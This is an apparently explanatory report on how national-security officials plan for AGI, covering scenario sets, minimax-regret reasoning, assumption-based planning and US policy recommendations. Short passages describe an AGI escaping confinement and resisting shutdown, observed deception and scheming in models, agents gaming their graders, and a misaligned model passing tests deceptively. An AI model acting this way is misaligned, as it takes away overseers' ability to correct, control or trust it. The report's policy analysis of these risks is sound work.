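# No-regret actions and hedges in national-security planning for AGI

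## How AGI scenarios become advice for security officials

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at or above human level. Experts disagree about when it will arrive, who will have it first and whether its developers will be able to control it. Defence and intelligence officials cannot settle these disagreements, but they still have to write budgets and war plans. In 2025 and 2026, research institutes, former officials and government foresight offices published a good deal of advice for them. Much of it describes several different futures, then recommends what governments should do now.

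RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation best known for defence studies, does much of this work. Staff at its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* have run hundreds of simulations in which officials, executives and academics rehearse disruptions that advanced AI might cause. Jim Mitre, who directs a RAND division on global risks, came from the Pentagon, where according to RAND he helped set up the Chief Digital and AI Office. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of AGI forecasting, also comes from RAND. Language models wrote most of its prose, and the human authors directed the work and checked the citations.

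Canada has produced two of the other examples. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, draws on a one-day meeting of about 30 security officials, researchers and industry representatives in Ottawa in March 2025. Their institute, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, hosted the meeting with the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet. The second example, *Foresight on AI* (2026), comes from Policy Horizons Canada, a federal foresight unit. The unit describes the report's four scenarios as tools for questioning assumptions, not as predictions.

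These circles overlap. Policy Horizons staff led two of the discussion groups in Ottawa, and Joel Predd, a RAND engineer, co-wrote several of the American papers. So agreement among several reports is weaker evidence than it would be if independent groups had written them.

The advice comes in four kinds. Most authors call an action no-regret if it is worthwhile in every future they considered. A common candidate is giving the government its own staff who can evaluate AI systems. A hedge leaves a country worse off in the future that planners expect, but better off if a different one arrives. Expanding retraining programmes before AI has displaced many workers would be a hedge against sudden automation. An indicator is an observable sign that a particular future is becoming more likely, such as growth in the share of AI research that AI systems carry out. A contingency plan is a response prepared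 in advance, with named authorities, resources and steps.

### What the authors mean by AGI

Groups define AGI differently. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI would have human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Sarma and colleagues define it as a system that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Cass-Beggs and da Mota picture "drop-in virtual workers" that can do anything an expert can do in front of a computer. They treat AGI as a brief stage before artificial superintelligence (ASI), which vastly exceeds human ability, because a developer with one human-level system could immediately run many copies of it at high speed.

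Forecasts also differ in what they count as the arrival of AGI. Sarma and colleagues separate the moment when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from its wide deployment and from measurable effects on the economy or the balance of power. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. Security officials have most reason to watch for the capability itself, because a model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous even before it goes on sale.

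Some authors doubt that AGI's arrival will be visible. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd call the threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable". At a meeting on "no regrets" actions convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), members of Congress and security experts broadly agreed that the risks grow as systems gain in reasoning and autonomy, and do not depend on a single milestone. If that is right, a government that waits for an agreed arrival date may start preparing too late.

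### Planning without agreed probabilities

Planners speak of deep uncertainty when experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or on the model for estimating them. AGI is a clear case, because no forecast of its arrival has yet been tested in a way that shows whose method works. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They cite a tournament in which AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records on short-term questions, deliberated for months about AI risk and still disagreed substantially.

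A scenario set is a group of contrasting descriptions of the future, written together so that planners can test a policy against each one. Scenario writers ask what the government would need if a particular future came about, and set aside which future is most likely.

Planners in defence ministries may argue about how likely a crisis over Taiwan is, but they prepare responses without waiting for agreement because the consequences would be so large. Sarma and colleagues want AGI treated the same way. They add that a probability alone gives an official little to act on, because someone who knows that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular policy would raise or lower that chance. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5 percent chance of AGI or ASI within five years would make it irresponsible to have no plan.

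Recent history gives some support to planning for the worst case. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) point to the attacks of September 11, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, each of which upset the foreign policy of a sitting American president. They argue that officials could see many of the underlying forces in advance but mostly failed to plan for the hardest form those forces might take.

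The Taiwan comparison is limited because planners there know the likely adversary and the geography, and much of their dispute is about likelihood, whereas planners for AGI also dispute what the event would consist of. A small chance of disaster is a good reason to write a plan, which is cheap, but a much weaker reason to adopt an expensive or dangerous policy. Sarma and colleagues concede that, taken to extremes, the appeal to catastrophic risk can justify almost any level of precautionary spending, while the losses from excessive caution, such as research that nobody pursued and start-ups that could not afford to comply, are hard to count.

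### Rivalry, misalignment and plateau

The many published scenarios mostly turn on three dangers or disappointments.

In a rivalry scenario, the main danger is that another state gains or misuses advanced AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise called Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. In the exercise, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend US$200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed a performance threshold it regards as AGI, and asks the US government for direct support. The players have to advise the president. The underlying fear is of what Mitre calls a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so effective that the victim cannot strike back.

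In a misalignment scenario, the danger comes from the AI systems themselves, which pursue aims their developers did not intend and cannot reliably correct. Mitre asked senators to consider an AGI, highly skilled at programming, that breaks out of its confinement and operates across the internet beyond human control. Even without malice, such a system would have an incentive to resist being turned off, because it could not reach its objective once shut down. Cass-Beggs and da Mota report that researchers have observed deception and scheming in existing models, and that leading experts say they do not yet know how to control AGI or ASI.

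The two dangers can require opposite remedies. In his interview with RAND, Mitre said, for example, that a crash programme to build AGI might secure an American lead but also provoke China into a race, while a moratorium might prevent a rogue system from emerging but let China pull ahead.

In a plateau scenario, AI progress stalls. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes one in detail in *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios. In its plateau scenario, developers run short of high-quality training data, and AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks. In early 2027 a fictional company, FrontierAI, stakes its position on a training run with five times the computing power of any public model, but the result is only modestly better. The chief executive lets slip a remark about a new "AI winter" and the shares of AI companies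 collapse, although people keep using the coding assistants and research tools they already have.

A plateau in AI capabilities would not necessarily be safe. In Cass-Beggs and da Mota's plateau scenario, AI spreads widely but barely improves, and attackers in cyberspace and biology benefit from it faster than defenders do.

The available measurements do not show the flattening of progress that the Centre for Future Generations envisaged by late 2026. Early in the year, Sarma and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours. In May, METR, which makes these estimates, put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Sarma and colleagues still placed the best models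 well below experts on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version of the test's hardest tier, according to the outlet QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch AI, which owns the test, declared that tier saturated. Anthropic said in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. That figure deserves some caution because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A plateau may still come, but officials who ask about AGI in late 2026 can already observe the trend.

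### From uncertain factors to recommendations

Getting from such pictures to advice takes five steps, at least in principle.

1. Choose the uncertain factors. The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 candidates. Its authors built their set mainly on two: whether AI-automated research speeds progress up or progress levels off, and whether one actor dominates or many compete. Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose three, namely the pace of capability gains (five values, from stall to exponential), whether people can reliably control the systems (yes or no), and the number of developers at the frontier (many, two or one).
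2. Write the scenarios. Five values times two times three gives 30 combinations, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota kept five.
3. List the options, meaning the policies a government could adopt.
4. Test each option in each scenario. With ten options and five scenarios this means 50 judgements, which an analyst can lay out as a grid.
5. Issue recommendations. Options that do well in every column are candidates for no-regret actions. Those that do well in only one may still be worth having as hedges or contingency plans.

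Published reports tend to be most open about the beginning and end of this chain. Cass-Beggs and da Mota are unusually open about how they chose their five scenarios. They favoured extreme futures because governments neglect them. They consider human control of a superintelligence highly unlikely, but kept two futures that feature it because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it. For systems short of AGI, they chose only controllable versions because weaker systems are easier to control. As a result, no scenario centres on an uncontrollable system below the level of AGI, though one allows for some loss of control. Including such a scenario could have led to different advice.

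Readers seldom see a response tested against every scenario. In their overview, Cass-Beggs and da Mota give each scenario its own responses, such as promoting adoption and strengthening cyber defences if AI stalls, or cooperating internationally to prevent uncontrollable ASI if that is the threat. They do not assess any one response across all five scenarios, which would have been informative. For example, promoting adoption looks sensible if AI stalls, because the gains then come from spreading existing tools. But in their scenario of rapid progress just short of AGI, they warn that adopting too little leaves a country behind its competitors, while adopting too much creates new vulnerabilities and may gradually push people out of decisions. Their final recommendations reflect these risks by asking governments to promote reliable tools and identify areas where adoption should be limited,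 but readers have to reconstruct the reasoning.

The Centre for Future Generations invites policymakers to stress-test their own policies against its scenarios. Sarma and colleagues sort policies themselves, into those that hold up across scenarios and those that depend on a particular timeline. They do this by argument, without a grid of policies against scenarios, and mostly for futures in which AGI comes sooner, later or by another technical route. They acknowledge that a sustained stagnation would substantially change the strategic landscape, but they do not develop that scenario in detail.

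The six runs of Two Moonshots give a rough idea of what a fuller test might find. Every group faced the same crisis. Predd and colleagues report that participants stressed that the government needs to understand frontier AI and build the staff and expertise to do so. On larger choices, the players split along their existing beliefs. Those more worried about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's. Players who put safety first were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. So even within a single scenario, only some of the advice held up under different assumptions. The runs leave open whether different scenarios would change the advice in the published reports.

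## What "no-regret", "robust" and "hedge" mean

Reports for security officials label some of their advice "no-regret" or "robust". These terms have fairly exact meanings in decision theory, most of which are based on how much a planner would forgo by making a choice if the future turned out differently.

### Measuring regret

Regret is the gap between what an option achieves in a scenario and what the best available option would have achieved there:

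regret = best payoff in the scenario − payoff of the option in that scenario

If the best policy for some future would have earned a country 90 points and the government's actual policy earns 50, the regret is 40. Regret measures how much better the country could have done, not how well it did, so it can be zero even in a catastrophe if no other policy would have helped.

The American statistician Leonard Savage turned this measure into a rule, called minimax regret. For each option, find the largest regret in any scenario, then choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. The rule requires no probabilities, which makes it attractive when experts cannot agree on any. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study of long-term planning, reports that Savage saw it as a practical rule of thumb for people who are vague about the probabilities but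 sure that, with some strategies, even the largest loss would be acceptable.

An example shows how the rule works. A government has four options. The crash programme is a state-funded drive to reach AGI first. Under negotiated restraint, the leading states agree to slow down. The preparedness package pays for government AI evaluators, better cyber defences and rehearsed emergency plans. The last option is to do nothing new. The payoffs are in made-up points, where higher is better, and regret is shown in brackets.

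| Option | Rivalry | Misalignment | Plateau | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 90 (0) | 0 (70) | 40 (30) | 70 |
| Negotiated restraint | 20 (70) | 70 (0) | 50 (20) | 70 |
| Preparedness package | 55 (35) | 40 (30) | 65 (5) | 35 |
| No new action | 50 (40) | 15 (55) | 70 (0) | 55 |

The crash programme is the best choice if the main danger is a rival state and the worst if it is misaligned AI. The reverse is true of restraint. Preparedness wins under Savage's rule because its largest regret is only 35, although it is not the best option in any of the three scenarios and so carries some regret in each.

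Other rules lead to the same choice here. An official who thought the three scenarios equally likely would also pick preparedness, which averages about 53 points. So would a cautious official who used the maximin rule, which compares only the worst payoff of each option.

Maximin and minimax regret can lead to different choices. Puppe and Schlag (2006) describe a central objection to maximin, that it focuses on the worst state of the world however low the payoffs there are. Suppose the government adds a fourth scenario in which AI causes a catastrophe whatever anyone does, with a payoff of −99 under restraint and −100 under everything else. Under maximin, restraint now wins because its worst payoff is one point higher. Under minimax regret, preparedness still wins because regret in the new scenario is at most 1. This is an advantage of minimax regret for AGI planning, where governments may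 be able to do least in some of the most frightening scenarios.

### What counts as no-regret

Strictly, a no-regret action has zero regret in every scenario. No row of the table qualifies, and few real policies would, because an action fails the test if a more specialised alternative does even slightly better in one scenario. Each option or scenario that planners add makes the test harder to pass.

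AGI reports often use "no-regret" in a looser sense, comparing the action with doing nothing rather than with the best alternative. Preparedness narrowly fails even this test because it is 5 points worse than no new action in a plateau, when much of the spending proves unnecessary. It is 5 points better under rivalry and 25 points better under misalignment.

"Low-regret" would be a fairer description. It means that the worst loss across the scenarios is small, so an author who uses it should say what the loss is measured against. Preparedness loses at most 5 points compared with doing nothing, but up to 35 compared with the best option in each scenario.

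A robust option does acceptably well across many scenarios, though it may be best in none. Lempert and colleagues also ask that it do reasonably well as judged by people with different values. This matters in AGI planning because a security official who mainly fears China and one who mainly fears rogue AI might fill in the same table with different numbers. Some planners set a minimum standard instead of computing regret. If the government requires at least 40 points in every scenario, only preparedness passes. If it requires 45, no option passes, and the government has to find a new one or accept the risk.

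Whether an action is a hedge depends on what planners expect. Officials who expect a plateau, and would otherwise do nothing new, lose 5 points by choosing the preparedness package if they are right, and gain 25 if misalignment turns out to be the danger. Officials who expect a rivalry, and would otherwise launch the crash programme, lose 35 points by choosing the same package if they are right. They gain 40 if misalignment turns out to be the danger and 25 in a plateau. The package is a hedge for both groups, but the second has much more reason to argue about the size of the loss.

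Several other precautions resemble hedges. *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty* (Gutfraind, 2023) lists more than 110 ways of coping with uncertainty. It separates contingency planning, which prepares an organisation to recover after a disruption, from resilient design, which lets a system absorb the shock. A hospital with its own generator can keep running when the power fails, whereas one with only a written plan for borrowing a generator has to wait for it to arrive. The paper also lists real options, which are investments that let someone profit from a good surprise later. A government that paid to reserve data-centre capacity it might never use would be buying something like a real option. Any of these precautions can be a hedge if it costs something in the expected future.

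### Assumption-based planning

RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when extrapolating from current trends no longer gave planners a believable picture of the next 30 years. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes the method mainly as a way to improve an existing plan. RAND later drew on it for a set of eight AGI futures.

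The first of its five steps is to list the plan's important assumptions, meaning those that would force the organisation to change its plan significantly if they proved false. Dewar's later book, *Assumption-based planning* (2002), calls these assumptions "load-bearing". They are not always the ones people in the organisation talk about most. For example, the Army had spent much money and effort preparing to fight alongside allies, but its plan would stay the same if it had to fight alone. It also took for granted that its long-range weapons would work, and without them the plan was in serious trouble. Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions behind the Army's concept for future operations, eight of which nobody had written down.

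Next, planners ask which important assumptions are vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event could make them fail within the period the plan covers. For the Army, the RAND team asked 16 experts to imagine waking from a 30-year sleep and having to guess what the Army's job now was. Before answering, each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world. The questions showed which changes the experts thought possible and important, such as the United Nations taking over as the world's policeman.

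The remaining steps produce signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly indicates that an assumption is becoming more or less vulnerable. A shaping action is an attempt to control whether the assumption fails. A hedging action prepares the organisation in case it does. Dewar and colleagues explain the difference with a picnic. Clearing a space indoors and deciding who will carry the food are hedges against rain, since they do nothing to prevent it. A shaping action would have to change the weather, which the picnickers can't do.

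Suppose a defence ministry assumes in its plans that the country's AI companies will always sell it their best models. A company's decision to keep its strongest system for internal use would be a signpost. Long-term supply contracts would be a shaping action. Training staff to work with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would be a hedge.

Dewar and colleagues also have a test for whether to act now or wait. Planners can wait if they expect a warning early enough to complete the action, or if they could complete it quickly after the assumption has failed. Otherwise they should consider acting in the current planning cycle. The test supports early action on anything slow to build, such as a vetted team of AI specialists, especially if Mitre and Predd are right that nobody may be able to tell when AGI has arrived.

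Hedging can interfere with shaping. Dewar and colleagues say that someone who meets a wild animal should stand still and look fierce, because backing away to get a head start may provoke an attack. Similarly, a government trying to persuade a rival to accept restraint may undermine its case by visibly preparing to race.

The method also handles combined failures poorly, which matters for AGI. Four vulnerable assumptions can fail in 15 combinations, too many for planners to work through, so Dewar and colleagues recommend studying each failure alone unless a particular combination clearly deserves attention. That is sensible advice for an Army staff, but the two main dangers of AGI may well occur together. A race with a rival could lead developers to skip safety tests and so produce the misaligned system that planners had treated as a separate scenario.

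The best anecdote in the method's favour is about the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell and comes from a book by Peter Schwartz. Shell was considering a gas platform in the North Atlantic that would cost billions of dollars, on the assumption that gas prices would stay high. Its planners worked out how political change in the Soviet Union could open Europe to cheap Soviet gas. Shell hedged by cutting the platform's cost and refusing to overpay for new oil fields. When oil prices collapsed, it bought reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier. One success chosen in hindsight is weak evidence, and Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works.

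### Actions that combine and actions that compete

Dewar and colleagues also tried their method on an early version of the Army's equipment plan, which ranked everything the Army might want regardless of cost. The list covered just about anything that could happen, so the assumptions behind it were too general to be useful. They concluded that a plan's important assumptions only become visible after planners have made difficult choices. A list of no-regret actions without a budget likewise doesn't show which assumptions matter.

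Some actions can be added to any strategy. Suppose, in the invented example, that a small unit of AI evaluators would add 3 points under rivalry, 6 under misalignment and 1 in a plateau, after its own costs, whichever of the four options the government chose. The unit would then improve every option in every scenario, so the government could set it up now while still debating the rest of its strategy. Other actions exclude one another. For example, a government cannot launch a crash programme while honouring an agreement to slow down.

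This partly explains why the players in Two Moonshots agreed on building government expertise but not on how to deal with China. Adding the evaluators raises every payoff in a column by the same amount, including the best one, so the regrets of the four strategies don't change. People who disagree completely about racing and restraint can therefore all support the unit, but their agreement does not bring them any closer to a strategy. In practice, the value of an action usually depends on the strategy it accompanies. Evaluators, for example, would probably have more to do during a crash programme than under a moratorium.

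Actions that can be added still use up money and people. Suppose the same specialists could instead help companies protect their model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained AI system, and this work would be worth 8, 5 and 0 points. A government that chose the evaluation unit would then give up 5 points under rivalry, while one that chose to protect the weights would give up 1 point in each of the other scenarios. Neither choice is strictly no-regret any more, although both looked harmless when the only alternative was doing nothing. Economists call the value of the displaced alternative the opportunity cost. If a report recommends 20 no-regret actions to a ministry with the staff for six, the ministry still has to choose among them, which is the hardest part of the decision.

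### Robust decision making

The invented table has only three scenarios, and which policy wins depends on which scenarios are included. Without the misalignment column, the crash programme wins, with a largest regret of 30 against 35 for preparedness. Without the rivalry column, restraint wins, with 20 against 30. The winner changes even though each policy's estimated results in the remaining scenarios stay the same. Cass-Beggs and da Mota kept five of their 30 combinations, so their choice of five could matter as much as anything they wrote about policy.

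The result also depends on how regret is measured. Lempert and colleagues describe relative regret, which divides the regret by the best payoff available in that scenario, on the reasoning that missing out on $100 hurts more when the best strategy would have earned $200 than when it would have earned $1 million. By this measure, preparedness stays ahead even without the misalignment column, with a largest regret of 39 percent against 43 percent for the crash programme. Because such a small change in the arithmetic reverses the result, it is a weak guide to choosing between the two.

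Robust decision making is an attempt to rely less on a few stories. Lempert and colleagues want planners to test their strategies against hundreds or even millions of computer-generated futures. The planners first specify four things:

- the uncertain factors outside their control;
- the actions open to them;
- the measures by which they and others will judge the outcome;
- the relationships that connect the other three, usually in the form of a computer model.

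The invented table has the first three, as columns, rows and points. It has no relationships, because someone simply made up the numbers.

The analysts then propose a strategy that they believe will do well whatever happens, and the computer searches for futures in which it has high regret. If it finds some, the analysts revise the strategy and try again, often by adding a rule for changing course when certain evidence appears. Lempert and colleagues tried this on sustainable development over the twenty-first century. None of the fixed strategies they tested, which ranged from staying the course to a crash effort, proved robust. They moved on to strategies that adapt over time, settled on one they called Safety Valve, and then looked for the futures in which it did worst. Decision-makers should finish such an exercise knowing which futures they have in effect decided to treat as unimportant.

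Lempert and colleagues regard leaving out a future that could matter as a worse mistake than including an impossible one, because analysts can look harder at any future that turns out to decide the result and delete it if it makes no sense. For AGI, this is a good argument against leaving out misalignment just because some officials find it far-fetched. But a planner who includes every imaginable catastrophe may end up with a strategy built around the strangest one. Savage himself listed excessive sensitivity to unlikely disasters among the faults of his rule.

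Probabilities can help once the analysis has narrowed the argument. Lempert and colleagues suggest asking how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. In the invented example, suppose officials put the chance of misalignment at 10 percent. The crash programme then has a higher expected payoff than preparedness only if the chance of rivalry is above about 44 percent. Two officials who disagree about whether that chance is 20 or 40 percent can stop arguing, since both should prefer preparedness. If one says 30 and the other 60, the disagreement is worth pursuing because it affects which option they should choose.

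The two RAND methods complement each other. Assumption-based planning needs no computer model and helps an organisation see how an existing plan might fail. Robust decision making needs a model, or something that can stand in for one, and helps people compare plans. Lempert and colleagues treat the signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions of assumption-based planning as a framework for designing adaptive strategies. *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (Popper, 2022), a chapter by one of those colleagues prepared for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, proposes organising national-security decisions around robust decision making.

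### When an extra option changes the winner

Under minimax regret, adding an option can change the choice among the others, even if the new option is not chosen. Many decision theorists regard this as a flaw.

Suppose the invented table gains a fifth row, an immediate halt to all advanced AI development. The halt is worth 120 under misalignment, 30 in a plateau and 0 under rivalry, because the rival cheats. Its largest regret is 90, so the government rejects it. But it raises the best payoff under misalignment from 70 to 120, which adds 50 points to every original option's regret under misalignment. The largest regret of preparedness rises to 80, while that of restraint stays at 70. The government therefore now chooses restraint, even though the payoffs of restraint and preparedness have not changed.

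The rule breaks a principle called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) contains a similar case, in which a regret minimiser named Ida is indifferent between three actions. When one of them becomes unavailable, she strictly prefers one of the remaining two, which no fixed ranking of the actions could explain.

*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that the problem is quite general. If an option is strictly the best in at least one scenario, someone can make it the minimax-regret choice by adding another alternative. Like the halt above, the new alternative has to do so well in that scenario that the regrets there far outweigh all the others. An official who wanted a crash programme could use this method as easily as one who wanted restraint. According to Lempert and colleagues, Savage had noticed related problems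 with groups. Participants can manipulate the result by lying about how much weight they give to different futures, and a view held by one person counts as much as a view held by fifty.

Defenders of the rule reply that only some additions can have this effect. *Maximin Safety* (2015) explains that an option that is not strictly the best in any scenario cannot change the ranking, because it leaves the best payoff in each scenario unchanged. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) formally states this weaker principle, called independence of never strictly optimal alternatives. An official who added a simple decoy, such as a badly run version of the preparedness package that was worse than the original in every scenario, would not change the regret of any existing option. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, goes further and treats the reversals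 as informative, because they reveal that a person perceives ambiguity.

The reply works if the added option is feasible. If officials could have carried out a halt worth 120 points, then by ignoring it they underestimated what they stood to lose from misalignment, and it is reasonable for them to reconsider. If nobody could have carried it out, it should not have been in the table. Planners can mostly avoid this problem by checking that any option that scores best in some column is feasible. For AGI, though, people often disagree about feasibility. Whether states could verify a halt is as contested as anything else in the field, so the objection still has some force.

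### How climate economists use the rule

Climate policy offers an example of minimax regret applied with explicit models. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 versions of a climate-economy model from published components. The versions differ in how they represent population and economic growth, the climate's response to emissions, the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming. The team computed the best path of emission cuts for each version, then calculated the regret of each of these 100 policies in every version, for a total of 10,000 cases. Where reasonable probabilities were available for uncertain numbers within a model, the team averaged over the possible values. They kept versions separate only where experts disagree about which model is right.

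The policy with the smallest maximum regret eliminates net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, nearly 30 years earlier than a policy that gives all 100 models equal weight. The dates differ because emitting too much carbon causes more regret than emitting too little. An excess of about 500 billion tonnes led to roughly four times as much regret, on average, as a shortfall of the same size, and about fifteen times as much in the worst cases. Most of the very high regrets came from models in which warming does lasting damage to economic growth.

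Rennels and colleagues also checked whether a few extreme cases had driven the result. When they chose the policy with the smallest average regret instead, the path up to 2050 was nearly the same. The main difference came after 2050, when the second policy waited several more decades before removing more carbon from the air than the economy emits.

AGI reports generally have no such models. Economists have competing equations for the damage from warming, but nobody has an accepted equation for how much a crash programme would raise the chance of losing control of an AI system, or for how Beijing would respond to such a programme. A reader who disagrees with how Sarma and colleagues sort their policies therefore can't change a number and see whether the sorting still holds. The climate result also depends on its scenarios, and would probably weaken if Rennels and colleagues left out the models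 with lasting damage to growth, but anyone can see which models those are and rerun the test without them.

Even without a model, an AGI report could use judgement to rank its options from best to worst in each scenario. The ranking would show whether any option is never beaten, and is therefore no-regret in the strict sense. Measuring how far the other options fall short of the best one in each scenario would require payoffs.

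## The recommendations that recur in most reports

Since the start of 2025, several American policy institutes have published lists of what the US government should do about AGI. Most of the lists include government staff who can test AI models, better information from the companies that build them, and emergency plans. How much weight this agreement deserves depends partly on how the institutes chose their recommendations.

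### How the authors chose their measures

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) grew out of the Federation's meeting on "no-regrets" actions. The organisation, which veterans of the Manhattan Project founded in 1945, brought about 80 people from government, industry, universities and civil society to the US Capitol on 18 September 2025. Its partner was the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, which also helped pay for the work. The panels covered the definition of AGI, the government's role and competition with China. Federation staff then drew up six options from the discussion and their own analysis:

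- define advanced AI by what it can do, such as automating research or working alone for long periods, and agree on signposts for those abilities;
- build the government's own capacity to test AI models, and set safety standards for high-risk uses;
- hold war games and write contingency plans for misuse, loss of control and AI-driven escalation between states;
- set up trusted channels through which AI developers can share information and report incidents;
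- create a coordination hub for the whole government, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center;
- work more closely with allies, especially those that matter to the AI supply chain.

The Federation reports "strong convergence" on the importance of no-regrets actions. It does not say how many people supported each option, and it notes that participants do not necessarily endorse any of them.

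In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues started from criteria instead. Fist and Khan, who work at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, are mainly concerned that AI systems may soon do most AI research themselves. Employees of AI companies had asked governments in an open letter to "pace" this work. Fist and Khan were unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm, so they looked for preparations worth making either way. Each measure had to target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It had to have few downsides, or clear benefits, even if automated research and its dangers proved unlikely. It also had to avoid penalising cautious companies and countries or creating a regulator that would be easy to misuse.

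The cost requirement is close to the looser meaning of "no-regret". None of the criteria concerns how a rival state might respond, which matters because the list includes tighter export controls.

*America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahmood, 2026) argues that AI will probably become able to speed up weapons research with little or no human help, and that the government must prepare because nobody knows whether this will take one year or ten. Mahmood writes for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, and rejects what he calls the "safetyism" and "doomerism" of earlier policy. His measures have four aims: understanding AI, leading in it, keeping it from adversaries and preparing for the threats it creates.

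The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that focuses on technological competition with China, began with the goal of winning that competition. Its *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a January 2025 memo to the president, compares American and Chinese models, ambitions and infrastructure, then lists what the United States needs to stay ahead. The staff expected "the next level of AGI" that same year. Because they assumed an early date, they did not look for measures that would also suit a late one, and they do not call their proposals no-regret.

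The table compares the four lists. A dash means that the measure is not among the authors' recommendations, though they may discuss it.

| Measure | Federation of American Scientists | Fist and colleagues | Mahmood | Special Competitive Studies Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing of AI models | Independent technical capacity | At least $84 million a year for one centre | Lead agencies for testing | – |
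| Thresholds or signposts | Based on capabilities | Based on risk from automated AI research | Real-time tracking of capabilities | – |
| Emergency planning | War games and contingency plans | Guidelines for a sudden jump in capability | Plans for cyber and biological crises | Attack options for the president |
| Information from developers | Trusted channels | Mostly public disclosure | – | – |
| Coordination | New hub | Commerce Department in the lead | Whole-of-government approach to adoption | Steering committee under the president |
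| International cooperation | Allies, especially in the supply chain | National AI institutes, and talks with China | – | Joint research and shared norms |
| Protection of model weights | – | Guidelines and a secure data centre | Security for the whole supply chain | Rules for protecting weights |
| Tighter export controls | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Defences against cyber and biological attack | – | Several national programmes | Resilience planning | – |
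| State-funded AGI programmes | – | – | – | Several "moonshots" |

The first six rows are the Federation's options, and Fist and colleagues support a version of each. Protecting model weights and tightening export controls appear in every list except the Federation's. Which measures count as the common core therefore depends on the choice of documents.

Other institutes make similar recommendations. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommends an interagency working group, contingency plans and common policies with allies. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, a RAND report (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), recommends more war games, more government expertise and more resilient infrastructure.

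### What the measures do and when they would be wasted

A government that can test AI models does not have to rely on companies' claims about them. Fist and colleagues would give this job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, with at least 184 staff. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* argues for such staff on the grounds that a small team of analysts could have foreseen trends such as AI's soaring demand for electricity years in advance, but the government had no such team. If AI stalled, some of the testers would have little to do, but their cost would be small relative to defence budgets. A more serious danger is that a misaligned model might behave well during tests, and officials might then trust it too much.

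Thresholds require little beyond staff time, but they are difficult to choose. Fist and colleagues give the example of an AI system that finds an efficient way to break a widely used encryption method, though they stress that they are not proposing it as a threshold. A badly chosen threshold could reassure officials while a danger grew elsewhere, or lead them to restrict harmless systems.

War games and contingency plans mainly take up senior officials' time. Some of that time would be wasted if AI progress stalled, though a plan for a large cyberattack would be useful even then. The Special Competitive Studies Project wants attack options that would let the president destroy, disrupt or delay AGI systems that another country had turned against the United States. These are riskier, because a rival that learned of them might prepare its own.

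Information from developers would be most valuable if AI became hard to control, because the first signs would probably appear inside a company. The Federation's proposed channels would let companies report problems without fear of punishment. CNAS warns that existing voluntary arrangements face obstacles and will probably be insufficient as companies have more to lose from openness. Fist and colleagues want Congress to require companies to disclose how they manage risk, but would leave the publication of scientific findings voluntary. They point to the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would make companies report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

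Publication could help China in a close race. Fist and colleagues accept that some new breakthroughs should stay secret, but reply that the leading Chinese companies probably already know the industry's general technical trends. This seems reasonable for broad trends, but companies and officials would still have to judge which discoveries were too sensitive to publish.

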